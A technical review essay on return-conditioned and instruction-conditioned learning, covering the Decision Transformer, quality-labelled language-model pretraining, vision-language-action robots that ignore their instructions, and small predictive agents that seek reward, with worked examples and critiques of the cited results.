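In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model of this kind on fixed sets of recorded behaviour. They turned each recording into a repeating sequence of three items: the *return-to-go* (the total reward from that step until the end), the state, and the action. A transformer reads the most recent steps and predicts each action. The loss counts only errors in the predicted actions. Training the model to predict states and returns as well did not improve performance.

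Suppose the simulated animal's hunger gauge starts at 6, and the reward at each step is the amount by which the gauge falls. A three-step recording might look like this:

| Step | Event | Gauge afterwards | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Walks down the corridor | 7 | −1 | −1 + 0 + 3 = 2 |
| 2 | Passes a door | 7 | 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| 3 | Eats | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Engineers can fill in the last column only after the recording has ended, so the model trains on known returns. When the model is used, the future rewards are unknown, so an operator enters the desired return instead. The program subtracts each reward from that number. If the operator enters 2 and the first reward is −1, the number becomes 3. It stays at 3 after the door and drops to 0 after the meal. The final number is the requested return minus the achieved one, so it is negative if the agent earned more than the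 operator requested.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with paths through a network of points, where each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal. They trained the model only on random walks. The walks that happened to be short had the highest returns, so a high return-to-go tends to accompany a step towards the goal. When given the highest returns as targets, the model produced shortest paths.

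In the simulated animal, a hardwired circuit could replace the operator and set the requested return to the gauge reading, which equals the reward for bringing the gauge back to 0. The requested return would then be high when the animal is starving and zero when it is fed. The network would act on hunger even though it was trained only to predict, provided that the designer supplied the circuit and the network had learned to use the return.

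### When the return adds information

Whether the network learns that depends on the recordings. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the relation, which follows from Bayes' rule. For separate actions and returns it is

P(a | x, R) = P(a | x) · P(R | x, a) / P(R | x),

where x is the situation, a the action and R the return. If every action available in a situation leads to the same spread of returns, the fraction is 1 and the return has no effect on the prediction.

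Suppose the recorded animals turned left at the fork half the time. A return of 3 followed 80% of left turns and 20% of right turns, and the other turns led to a return of −1. Knowing that the return was 3 raises the probability of a left turn from 0.5 to 0.8, so the return adds about 0.28 bits of information about the turn. If a return of 3 had followed half of the turns in each direction, it would add 0 bits, and a well-trained model would turn left half the time whichever return the operator requested.

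The formula also shows how an informative return can lead to a bad choice. If left turns always earn 3, while right turns earn 5 one time in ten and −1 otherwise, every recording with a return of 5 contains a right turn. A model asked for 5 will therefore turn right, for an average return of −0.4, because it predicts what an animal that earned 5 did, even though that animal was lucky. Chen and colleagues suggest giving the model a distribution of returns instead of a single number in settings where chance matters.

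A return can also be redundant. Suppose a skilled animal always turns left and earns 3, and a novice always turns right and earns −1. If engineers recorded both in the same light, the return determines the turn and adds 1 bit of information. If they recorded the skilled animal by day and the novice by night, the brightness of the image already reveals the turn, so the return adds 0 bits even though it matches the turn every time. No recording shows an animal earning 3 at night, so the loss does not determine what the network will do when an operator asks for a return of 3 at night.

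The history can identify the animal as well as the light can. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) counts all earlier observations, actions and rewards as part of the Decision Transformer's situation x. A few steps of fast, steady running may show that a skilled runner made the recording, after which the return would add little. When Chen and colleagues cut the model's input from 50 steps to one, its score in the game Pong fell from 106 to 2.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player. They suggested that the longer history may help the model identify which policy produced the actions.

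The Decision Transformer's advantage over plain copying, which predicts actions without a return, depended on the recordings used for training. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on three simulated running bodies, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, using a scale on which an expert scores 100. On recordings of a single half-trained policy, both methods averaged 61.4. On recordings of everything an agent had done while learning, from its first attempts to moderate skill, the Decision Transformer averaged 62.0 and copying 22.9. With half the recordings from an expert and half from the half-trained policy, the Decision Transformer averaged 100.8 and copying 58.7. The gap was larger in a task where the agent had to pick up a key and later reach a door. After training on 10,000 recordings of random movement, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and copying 1.6%.

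Returns still varied across the single policy's recordings, but much of that variation may have come from chance or from differences already visible in the state. If so, the return could not have helped much, and the scores suggest it didn't.

### Requested and achieved returns

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that operators generally ask a model for more than the maximum possible return. A model that had learned one good way of behaving and ignored the request would also score well, so a high score does not prove that a model responds to requests. A better test is to ask for several different returns and compare each with what the agent achieves.

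Chen and colleagues found that the returns they requested and the returns the model achieved were highly correlated on every task. In Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker, the two matched almost perfectly. In Seaquest, the model could respond to requests for returns above the best in its recordings.

Three years later, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, reported much poorer control. They trained a Decision Transformer on recordings of Ant, another simulated body, and tracked the remaining request during each episode. Whatever return they had requested, the remainder fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero, so the agent did not slow down as it approached its target. To find out why, they examined the model's *attention*, the weights a transformer uses to combine its inputs. These weights add up to 1, so more weight on one input leaves less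 for the others. In the first layer, most of the weight went to the states and very little to the returns.

Low attention to the returns is weak evidence by itself that a model neglects them. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that the earlier returns in the sequence are redundant. Each differs from the current return-to-go only by the rewards in between, which don't help the decision if the observations and actions already contain everything relevant. A model could therefore put little weight on most of the returns without making worse decisions. The stronger evidence is that the Ant agent kept going when its requested return had reached zero.

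Tanaka and colleagues changed the network so that it could not bypass the return. They separated the returns from the states and actions and added two components. The first applies attention only to the returns, so all of its attention weight goes to them. The second rescales and shifts the internal representation of each state and action by amounts computed from the return at the same step. They did not change the loss.

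They then requested seven evenly spaced returns, from near the lowest to near the highest in the recordings, and measured the average distance between requested and achieved returns. On a scale where the lowest request is 0 and the highest is 100, an agent that ignored the request and always earned 50 would have an average error of 28.6.

On recordings from a whole course of learning, the Decision Transformer's error averaged 12.7 across four bodies, while the new model's averaged 3.4. For Ant alone, the error fell from 23.2 to 3.5. On recordings of a single half-trained policy, the Decision Transformer averaged 28.5 and the new model 20.0. The error for HalfCheetah barely changed, from 36.9 to 36.3, and both models did worse on that task than an agent that ignored the requested return and always achieved a middling one. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the extremely uneven spread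 of returns in the recordings. Their new network could make the requested return harder to ignore, but it couldn't add examples of behaviour that the recordings lacked.

Overall, the error fell by 44.6% on the simulated bodies and by 65.5% on four Atari games, where much of the gain came from Qbert. (The paper's introduction gives different percentages, which don't match its tables.) Both new components helped. The one that uses only the current return helped more on the simulated bodies, as the redundancy argument implies, but the other helped more in most of the Atari games.

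The 2021 and 2024 findings conflict less than they appear to. Chen and colleagues tested their running bodies on recordings from a whole course of learning. On the same kind of recordings, Tanaka and colleagues measured errors of only 7 to 12 for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Their worst results came from Ant and from single-policy recordings, neither of which the 2021 test included. A high correlation is also easier to achieve than a low error, since an agent that always earned 30 more than requested would have a perfect correlation. The Pong results are harder to reconcile, because Chen and colleagues reported an almost perfect match and Tanaka and colleagues reported an average error of 20.

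### Checking requests against estimated values

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) changes the loss instead. Its method, Q-ALIGN DT, uses a critic to rate each action by its estimated value Q. During training, the model predicts one action for the return in the recording and another for the same return shifted up or down by a random amount. If the critic rates the action for the higher return below the action for the lower one, the loss grows by the difference between the two ratings.

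Suppose the request rises from 2 to 3 and the estimated value of the action falls from 2.4 to 1.9. The penalty is 0.5. There would be no penalty if the value had risen to 2.6 or if the action had stayed the same, so a model whose actions never depended on the request would satisfy the rule. Either the recordings or the corrections still have to make the model respond to the request.

Yang and Zhang requested returns across the benchmark's whole range, including returns far above those in some of the recordings. They measured error as the square root of the average squared difference between requested and achieved scores. The table gives their results on nine sets of recordings. QT is an earlier method that trains a similar model to prefer actions with high estimated values.

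| Recordings | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned | QT | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker, whole course of learning | 18.7 | 14.3 | 35.9 | 6.4 |
| Hopper, whole course of learning | 11.4 | 6.5 | 39.7 | 10.1 |
| HalfCheetah, whole course of learning | 30.9 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Walker, half-trained policy | 30.7 | 18.7 | 38.3 | 6.3 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 16.1 | 15.0 | 31.4 | 8.4 |
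| HalfCheetah, half-trained policy | 29.2 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 12.4 |
| Walker, half-trained and expert | 18.9 | 10.2 | 63.7 | 6.8 |
| Hopper, half-trained and expert | 16.9 | 8.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert | 19.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 1.2 |

Q-ALIGN DT had an average error of 9.0, compared with 21.4 for the Decision Transformer and 18.6 for the return-aligned model. QT's average error was 34.2, although it reached higher top scores than the Decision Transformer on all of these tasks. Training QT towards valuable actions made it run well but follow requests for lower scores poorly. A reward-like teaching signal can therefore make an agent competent while leaving it insensitive to the input meant to direct it.

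Yang and Zhang report that several of the models hardly responded to requests in HalfCheetah, and the errors are consistent with this. If the requests are evenly spread from 0 to 100, an agent that always scored 50 would have an error of about 29, and the Decision Transformer's error with the half-trained policy's recordings was 29.2. But an agent's error also rises when requests exceed the scores it can reach. The Decision Transformer's best score on those recordings is about 43, and an agent that met every request up to 43 and scored 43 on the rest would still have an error of about 25. Q-ALIGN DT reaches 65, for which the same calculation gives about 12, close to the 12.4 that Yang and Zhang measured. Its advantage probably comes partly from running faster and partly from responding to requests.

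The return-aligned model had an error of 50.2 on one HalfCheetah task, where Tanaka and colleagues had found an error of only 1.8 on their own scale. Requests for returns outside the recorded range may also explain this high error, because a network that cannot bypass the return may go badly wrong when the return is unlike any in its training data.

Besides the new loss, Yang and Zhang added a small convolutional layer that helps the model pass on information from the return. Removing this layer raised the average error on the half-trained policy's recordings from 9.2 to 14.2 but had almost no effect on the best score.

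In a further test, they took the version trained on recordings of half-trained and expert HalfCheetah agents and had it run at set speeds, a task it had never trained on. They controlled it only by converting each speed into a requested return. It earned −142 on average, compared with −765 for the Decision Transformer and −122 for MACAW, a method trained on the speed task itself. The conversion is unusually easy in HalfCheetah because returns there depend largely on speed. All of these experiments took place in simulation. In maze tasks, where rewards are rare, the method needed extra preparation to get a reliable critic.

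### Quality labels in a language model's training text

The same approach works on text, with a label for quality in place of the return. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence in a language model's training data for toxicity, such as insults and threats. They put a "good" marker before each sentence whose toxicity score was low enough and a "bad" marker before the rest, except for 1% of sentences, which they left unmarked. The model learned to predict the text as usual. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" marker and prevented it from producing either marker. They note the resemblance to the Decision Transformer.

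The models were small, with 124 million adjustable weights, and were trained on 3.3 billion *tokens*, or pieces of words. The classifier gave an average toxicity probability of 0.0141 to text from a standard model and 0.0011 to text from the model with markers. Both models learned from the same documents, so a model that ignored the marker should have written much like the standard one. The drop is therefore good evidence that the marker affected the output.

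The classifier computes the marker from the sentence, so the sentence determines the marker. Because mutual information is symmetric, the marker provides as many bits about the sentence as the preceding text leaves unknown about the marker. This is 1 bit at the start of a document that is equally likely to be good or bad, but only 0.08 bits after a page of abuse that makes a "bad" marker 99% certain.

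A "good" marker therefore rarely follows abusive text in the training data, which may be one reason why control was incomplete. When Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that provoked toxic replies, the toxicity scores kept rising over ten rounds, though they stayed well below the standard model's.

The markers also let the model learn from bad text without reproducing it. Removing the bad documents from the training data also lowered toxicity, but it made the model noticeably less capable on two of the three tasks Korbak and colleagues studied. Adding the markers late was less effective. On a second task, avoiding personal details such as email addresses, the model trained with markers throughout produced 0.0013 detected items per character, compared with 0.0018 for one that received them only in the second half of training.

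In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a label differently, in a model with 1.7 billion weights. They inserted a warning tag at random positions in unsafe passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never put it in safe text. The words before a tag have often already shown that the passage is unsafe, so the tag may add little as an input. But the model can easily learn to predict it, by giving it a probability of about 5% in unsafe text and almost zero elsewhere.

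When the model is used, a search procedure extends the text in several ways without anyone setting the tag. It checks the probability the model assigns to the tag after each extension and discards the half of the extensions for which that probability is highest. It then picks the most likely of the remaining extensions. As Demski's argument would suggest, the model only predicts the tag, and a procedure outside the model turns that prediction into behaviour.

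Maini and colleagues measured how often harmful requests succeeded after further training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The rate was 38.8% for a model trained on raw web text, 43.8% when they kept only the safest text, and 20.0% when they used rewritten unsafe text, examples of refusals, and moral explanations. Adding the tag and the search lowered it to 8.4%. The rate was about 30% when they introduced the tag only after standard pretraining. Comparing the last two rates probably overstates the benefit of early tagging, because the model with late tags seems to have lacked the rewritten text too.

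Korbak and colleagues' model and the Decision Transformer both learned by predicting recorded data with a quality label among the inputs. The label had a large effect on the language model's output but sometimes almost none on how the Decision Transformer moved the running bodies. One likely reason is that a toxicity marker describes only the next sentence, while a return-to-go adds up the rewards of all the remaining steps, so a single action may hardly change it. Korbak and colleagues found that their markers worked substantially better on individual sentences or lines than at the coarser scale of earlier work. A return counted over the next few steps might similarly give the simulated animal's network more information about its next movement, but it would leave out any meal beyond those steps.

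## Robot policies that disregard their instructions

Robots that follow written instructions are a large-scale test of whether a learner uses an input that describes its goal. A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl in the drawer", and outputs the robot's next movements. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model already trained on large collections of images and text. Many add a second network, the *action expert*, to turn that model's internal activity into motor commands. They then train the system on recorded demonstrations, with a loss that measures how far its predicted movements are from the demonstrator's.

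An instruction comes from outside the robot and doesn't reflect the robot's own needs. It stands in for a drive only in the sense that it is a goal signal, and researchers can measure how much that signal helps with prediction. They can also change the instruction while keeping the scene the same, which directly tests whether the robot ignores it.

### Scenes that give the instruction away

People who record demonstrations often repeat one task many times in one scene. If a cabinet almost always appears with the instruction "open the cabinet", the image nearly determines the instruction. By the bound derived earlier, the instruction can then add very little:

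I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

where a is the action, ℓ the instruction and v the image.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assume in *APT* that H(ℓ | v) is at most a small number ε, because each recording pairs many images with a single instruction and recordings of different tasks rarely contain similar images. Under this assumption, a policy that ignores the instruction can come within ε of the lowest possible loss.

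An instruction can be important at a few moments even if it adds little information on average. Suppose a recording has 100 images, and only the first five leave it unclear which of two objects the robot should fetch. After that, the arm's position shows which one. The instruction adds at most 0.05 bits per image on average, but a robot that ignores it may reach for the wrong object and never recover.

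Lian and colleagues measured how well a model could perform tasks from images alone. They trained one model with the instructions hidden and compared its success rate with that of an ordinary model on two simulated benchmarks, RoboCasa and LIBERO.

| Tasks | Images only (%) | Images and instruction (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| RoboCasa | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
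| LIBERO Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

In LIBERO Goal, ten tasks share one scene. If they are equally common, the opening image leaves about 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the instruction, and a robot that picks a task at random is right 10% of the time. The image-only model did no better. In the other three LIBERO sets, each scene goes with one task, so the model hardly needed the instruction.

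These results show that the instruction was often unnecessary, but not that an ordinary model ignores it. In a further experiment, Lian and colleagues trained models on recordings of real robots and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different. The image-only model had a training loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the ordinary model, and failed almost every test episode. Lian and colleagues treat this failure as their main evidence that ordinary models take a visual shortcut. But their ordinary model succeeded 55.2% of the time, so it had probably learned to use its instructions to some extent.

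### Which solution training finds

The bound limits how much a policy loses by ignoring its instructions, but it does not imply that training will produce such a policy. In *APT*, Xu and colleagues argue that a policy based on images alone is simpler, so gradient descent from a randomly initialized action expert is biased towards it, but they do not prove this bias. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), went further and concluded that the shortcut makes the final model a vision-only policy.

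Whether ignoring the instruction is simpler depends on how easily the network can infer the task from the image. The two-weight predictor kept using both an observation and its exact copy, and Hermann and Lampinen's networks relied more on whichever feature was easier to read. The words "tomato sauce" might be easier for a network to use than the appearance of one can among several. When the image and the instruction carry the same information, the bound allows both policies that use the instruction and policies that ignore it, and experiments on trained robots have found both.

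### Taking the instruction away

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examined five vision-language-action models in more than 420,000 episodes, nearly all simulated. The models were π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 (3 billion weights each), OpenVLA-OFT (7 billion), X-VLA (about 1 billion) and SmolVLA (450 million). A sixth model, ACT, takes no instructions and served as a control.

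The researchers changed the instruction and recorded whether the robot still completed the original task. The table compares results with correct and empty instructions on LIBERO Object, where the scene usually indicates the task, and LIBERO Goal, where it does not.

| Model | Object, correct (%) | Object, empty (%) | Goal, correct (%) | Goal, empty (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
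| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 | 0.0 | not reported | not reported |

Without an instruction, four of the models did much better on Object than on Goal, as would be expected from the bound. OpenVLA-OFT's score on Object hardly changed. The score of a separate SmolVLA model, trained for the MetaWorld benchmark, fell only from 85% to 82% on easy tasks but from 62% to 41% on hard ones.

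An empty instruction withholds information, but it may also disrupt a model because it is unlike anything in the training data. Instructions that name the wrong object avoid this problem. When the instruction named something else, X-VLA still completed the original Object task in 60 to 90% of episodes, and GR00T did so in 50%. On Goal, the same change reduced X-VLA's success rate to between 4 and 10% and GR00T's to zero.

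When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes. It had probably never learned from negated commands, so this shows that it disregarded the word "not" rather than the whole sentence. Changing the object's name had no statistically significant effect on where π0.5's arm ended up. Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to start a task but doesn't use the name to decide where to move. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with its 92.6% success on Goal, where the scene doesn't indicate which of the ten tasks to do. Other words in the instruction may have guided it, or the test may have missed a real effect of the object's name.

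### Instructions that are ignored but not lost

A model might disregard its instruction because the instruction never reaches the layers that choose movements. To check this, Grant and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the type of instruction from the model's late layers. They report over 99% accuracy for every model that takes instructions, but their detailed results include this measurement only for π0.5 (99.3%). For OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T, they instead list how accurately a probe identified the task, which might be possible from the image alone.

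The policy's late layers register what kind of instruction the robot received, even on tasks where changing the instruction barely changes what the robot does. This is direct evidence that a policy can ignore a signal that is still present in its layers. The claim holds only for those tasks, since π0.5 lost most of its success on Object when the instruction was empty. The probes also distinguished kinds of instruction, such as empty and negated ones, which is easier than identifying the object a sentence names.

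Another experiment showed that the stored instruction can control behaviour in four of the models. Grant and colleagues replaced each instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then edited one layer of the vision-language part to restore the activity that the real instruction had produced. On Goal, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes with filler, 139 with the real instruction and 137 with the edit. A simpler edit, which pushed the activity in a single direction, gave 113 successes, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same size. Similar edits worked in X-VLA, GR00T and SmolVLA but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert. The experiment didn't test whether an edit could override a competing instruction.

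The action expert seems to turn the chosen goal into movements towards particular places. When the researchers copied activity from one task into the last two layers of π0.5's action expert during another, the arm followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a real arm, they recorded the activity and then moved the object 10 to 15 cm. With the recorded activity copied in, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, but without it the arm went to the new position. The policy can therefore use the current scene, but its last layers already contain coordinates, which are copied along with the activity.

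### A model that needed its instruction

The SmolVLA model trained on LIBERO is a clear exception to the pattern. Without an instruction, it failed all 500 Object episodes, although Lian and colleagues' image-only model succeeded on 99.6% of the same kind of task. The 500 episodes covered only ten tasks, each repeated from one fixed starting layout. But the failure also appeared in a smaller test, where the model succeeded in 11 of 12 episodes with the true instruction and in none of 12 when the instruction was empty, irrelevant or only one word piece long.

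The content of the instruction affected SmolVLA's performance, even where a network could have learned the task from the image. In the editing experiment, filler replaced the instruction. Restoring the activity from the correct instruction then gave 44 successes in 50 episodes, while edits taken from other tasks gave 1 in 150. This makes it unlikely that SmolVLA just needed some familiar sentence to start moving.

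Grant and colleagues conclude from their results that models use the instruction only when the scene doesn't reveal the goal. The SmolVLA result contradicts this as a general rule and counts against the idea that gradient descent always leads to the vision-only solution. The MetaWorld model has the same basic design as SmolVLA but hardly needed its instructions on easy tasks, so the difference probably comes from the training data or procedure.

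### Rewarding what the scene does not reveal

*LangForce*, the method that Lian and colleagues propose, rewards actions that make the instruction easier to guess. In principle, the reward is

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v).

If an image makes two instructions equally likely and the robot's action shows with certainty which one it received, the reward is 1 bit. If the image had already made the instruction 99% certain, the reward could be at most about 0.014 bits. Averaged over the demonstrator's actions, the reward is the same conditional mutual information as before, so the method cannot add information that the recordings lack. It can give more weight to the few moments when the instruction matters.

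The method inserts 64 learned tokens between the vision-language model and the action expert. Training runs these tokens once before the instruction, with access only to the image, and once after it, with access to both. The reward measures how much better the language model predicts the instruction with the image-only tokens than without them. Lian and colleagues prevent training from raising the reward by worsening the prediction made without the tokens.

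This implementation doesn't quite match the formula. The tokens in the reward depend only on the image, so they can't give the language model any information that the image lacks. The method may therefore work for a different reason from the one Lian and colleagues give. In SimplerEnv, it raised the average success rate over 480 trials from 55.2% to 66.5%, with larger gains on tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate.

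### Separating possible actions from the requested one

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* divides the policy into two factors:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π_p(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a).

The first, π_p, proposes actions that suit the scene. The second, L, scores how well each action fits the instruction. For example, π_p might assign a probability of 0.7 to grasping the soup and 0.3 to grasping the milk. If the instruction is "pick up the milk" and L scores the soup 0.05 and the milk 0.95, the products are 0.035 and 0.285. Dividing each by their sum gives a probability of 0.89 that the robot reaches for the milk.

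For grasping, Xu and colleagues use an existing model to propose grasps and train a small network to score them. That network receives each patch of the image weighted by how well it matches the instruction, which makes the instruction harder to bypass. Tanaka and colleagues' changes to the Decision Transformer, which sometimes neglected the requested return, similarly make the return harder to bypass. For movements after the grasp, Xu and colleagues first train a network without language, then freeze it and add layers that take the instruction as input. They train these layers on a separate half of the data so that the layers can't just repeat what the first network memorized.

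Xu and colleagues argue that the second stage must learn to use language because only the instruction can still lower the loss. By their own bound, however, it can lower the loss by at most ε, the same small amount as before. Their claim that the instruction adds no more information to the frozen network's features than to the original image is also not true in general. If those features had discarded the difference between soup and milk, the instruction would add more information to them than to the image, which still shows the difference.

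### Training the action expert first

*APT* keeps the two stages but continues training the first network in the second stage. In the first stage, the action expert learns from images and actions while the vision-language model stays fixed. In the second, engineers double the expert's layers, give it the instruction as input and train it further, with or without adjusting the vision-language model. Xu and colleagues reason that a randomly initialized expert sends noisy corrections into the vision-language model and damages its ability to process language, and that a partly trained expert does less damage.

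The tests used simulated pick-and-place tasks with varied layouts and instructions. In the versions that also adjusted the vision-language model, pretraining the expert raised success from 88% to 98% on familiar objects, from 56% to 84% on new objects and from 66% to 92% with new containers. With new objects in new surroundings, success rose from 34% to 58%. Without pretraining, blocking the expert's corrections to the vision-language model gave no consistent benefit, and success with new containers was only 40%. Blocking those corrections is therefore not enough by itself, and why pretraining helps remains uncertain.

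LIBERO-PRO is a harder test. One version swaps the positions of objects but keeps the instruction, and another keeps the scene but names a different object, so repeating a learned movement fails in both. The table averages the results Xu and colleagues report for four sets of tasks.

| Policy | Objects moved (%) | Different object named (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| π0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 |
| LangForce | 7 | 21 |
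| APT, vision-language model fixed | 20 | 18 |
| APT, vision-language model adjusted | 27 | 28 |

LangForce responded to new instructions much better than π0.5 but performed worse when objects moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that it relies too heavily on language and neglects the visual cues it needs to adapt. APT improved on π0.5 without this trade-off, though even its better version failed more than 70% of the time. On a real robot, APT succeeded in 90 of 110 pick-and-place trials and π0.5 in 63. The two models differ in design and training data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about pretraining than the simulated tests are.

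All of these methods try to get more from recordings in which the instruction can be predicted from the scene. Engineers can also record different tasks in the same scene. The ordinary models learned to follow instructions on LIBERO Goal because the same scene appeared with ten different tasks. Similarly, recording a living animal at the fork both when it is hungry and when it is fed would make the hunger gauge useful.

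## Simulated agents with bodily needs

Eating lowers an agent's hunger, whereas a robot's actions don't change the instruction it was given. Researchers have built small simulated agents with signals that, like hunger, change with what the agent does, and have trained some by prediction and others by reward.

### Reward-seeking from prediction and noise

*Neuron-level Prediction and Noise can Implement Flexible Reward-Seeking Behavior* (Li, Brenner and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that seek reward although no part of them learns from reward. The work began with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Li's doctoral thesis, *Adding to and building up very small nervous systems* (2024), lists things the worm does that no existing algorithm does all at once, such as acting without supervision, adapting to injury and switching between goals.

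The smallest of the networks has two neurons. The activity of the input neuron is x₀, the activity of the motor neuron is x₁, and a connection of weight W runs from one to the other. If s is the signal from the senses, the network lowers

E = ½(s − x₀)² + ½(x₁ − W x₀)².

The first term is the error in matching the signal, and the second is the error in predicting the motor neuron from the input neuron. At every step the network adjusts its activities and then its weight by gradient descent, and adds a little random noise to each. The motor neuron also controls two levers. It presses one that sets s to 0.5 when x₁ is above zero, and otherwise presses one that leaves s at 0.

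Suppose W is 0.4. At the rewarding lever, x₀ settles at 0.5 and x₁ at 0.2, so noise has to push the motor neuron down by 0.2 before the network changes levers. At the empty lever, both activities settle at 0, which is exactly where the choice flips, so the slightest upward push is enough. The network therefore leaves the empty lever much more easily than the rewarding one. It still leaves the rewarding lever now and then, because noise makes W drift, and when W is close to zero, a small push is enough there too.

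Without noise, the networks stayed wherever they started and pressed the rewarded lever 51% of the time, which is about chance. At the best noise setting they pressed it 95.7% of the time. But with heavy noise in the weight and none in the activities, they pressed it only 5.9% of the time. Noise in the weight reaches the motor neuron only when the input neuron is active, so the networks' activity was less noisy at the unrewarded lever. The networks settle into behavior that keeps their activity stable, and whether that behavior leads to reward depends on where the noise enters.

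Li and colleagues then gave networks 30 hidden neurons and six actions, which produced evenly spaced levels of input. Over time the networks came to choose the action that produced the most input, rather than any action that produced some. When the researchers reversed the order of the input levels after 250,000 steps, the networks learned to choose the new best action over the next 500,000 steps.

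The networks settle on the largest input because two sources of error pull the weights in opposite directions. An input that keeps changing is hard to predict, and large weights prevent these changes by holding the network to one action. But large weights also amplify the network's internal noise, so small weights give a lower loss. When the input is large, small weights are enough to hold the network to one action. Suppose the motor neuron needs a push of 0.5 to maintain the action. An input of 1 provides this with a weight of 0.5, but an input of 0.2 needs a weight of 2.5. Noise in the input neuron adds error in proportion to the square of the weight, so it adds 25 times as much error at the smaller input. Li and colleagues confirmed that the weights shrank as the networks learned.

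In a harder test, the agent moved around a landscape where some places were worth more than others. Its input was the change in value between steps, not the value itself. In 1,000 trials of 500,000 steps each, the agents spent more time in higher-value places. Few got stuck on one peak, and 908 of them spent over a tenth of the trial in each of at least three of the landscape's four quarters. When the peak moved every 50,000 steps, the agents followed it.

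### Why prediction did not suppress this signal

These networks are trained only to predict, yet a reward signal governs what they do. This is consistent with the claim that prediction lets a network stop using a drive signal, because that claim concerns a signal that doesn't improve the prediction of something else. Here the signal s is the prediction target, so the term (s − x₀)² directly penalizes the network for losing it. Requiring a world model to predict the gauge would have the same effect.

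The agent's action also sets the signal at the next step. If an action took an hour to affect the signal, as a meal takes time to affect blood sugar, the network would probably have changed actions many times before the result arrived, and staying on the right action longer would no longer work.

The result is a partial exception to Demski's argument that a predictor cannot credit its actions for their consequences. Li and colleagues deliberately ruled out such credit. If they had written the lever's effect on s into the loss before deriving the updates, the motor neuron would have learned to change s, but they did not allow this because the information isn't local to the neuron. The networks still find the reward, much as a marble on a shaken tray spends most of its time in the deepest dent. This selection by stability can replace credit assignment when consequences are immediate.

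The method in its current form would regulate hunger poorly. The simulated animal's gauge reads 10 when the animal is starving, so a network that favours large inputs would tend to keep it starving. Engineers could reverse the gauge to measure fullness, but the network has no set point, so nothing in it would make the animal stop eating. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested the method only in simple environments, and that it isn't clear how the method would represent something unpleasant.

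One of their later experiments suggests a more promising connection. They gave agents two kinds of reward in the same landscape, and the agents showed no consistent preference. Then they slowed the adjustment of the network's activities whenever one kind of reward signal arrived, and the agents strongly preferred that kind. Switching the slowdown from one reward to the other every 50,000 steps also switched the preference. The researchers used a timer, but a hunger circuit could also slow the adjustment to food signals when the body needs food. Hunger would then affect behaviour without being an input to the predictor, so training couldn't reduce the weight on it.

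### An agent that avoids prediction errors

In *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, Pae (2026) trained an agent only on its error in predicting the next observation, without any external reward. Pae wanted to model a "perspective", a slowly changing internal state that affects how an agent takes in its surroundings. The agent has a fast internal state that follows the current observation, and a slow one that a decoder uses to predict the next observation for each action the agent could take.

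The agent moves around a grid divided into three zones of 5 by 9 tiles. The zones have the same layout and differ only in how noisy their observations are. In the first 20 episodes of training, the agent wandered through all three. By episodes 180 to 200, it stayed almost entirely in the most predictable zone.

This is the behaviour that the dark room problem describes, and Demski's argument explains why it appeared here. Although prediction error is the only thing the agent learns from, the error does two jobs. It trains the decoder, and it also trains the policy by reinforcement: if an action is followed by a larger error than usual, the policy becomes less likely to repeat it. Pae's policy is the added reinforcement learner that Demski had said a predictive network would need. (As printed, the formula for the policy's loss has the opposite sign and would favour actions that lead to large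 errors, but the description and the results both fit the version given here.)

The agent has no hunger or any other bodily signal. Pae explains in the first footnote that the slow state was originally meant to combine perception with interoceptive signals (which report the body's internal condition), touch and other bodily sensations, and a representation of the body's layout. Pae limited the design to external inputs for simplicity and left the bodily ones for future work. The omission therefore isn't evidence that prediction suppresses bodily signals, since Pae chose it for simplicity and does not report a version in which the agent had them and disregarded them.

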